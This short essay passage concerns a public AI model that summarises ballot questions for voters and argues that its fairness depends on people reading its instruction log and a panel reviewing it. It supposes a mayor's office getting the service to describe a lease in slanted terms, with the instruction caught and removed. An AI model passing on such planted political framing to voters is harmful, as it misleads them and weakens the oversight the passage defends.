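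The public assistant can offer a good summary without domination, but only while other people keep checking its instructions. Suppose that three weeks before the vote, the mayor's office persuades the service to describe the lease as "bringing in investment". The instruction appears in the log that night, the campaign against the lease finds it, and the panel removes it. The voter may never hear about it. If nobody reads the log, or the panel hasn't met since the spring, she is as exposed as she was to the company, and the people who want her to vote yes hold the power over her.
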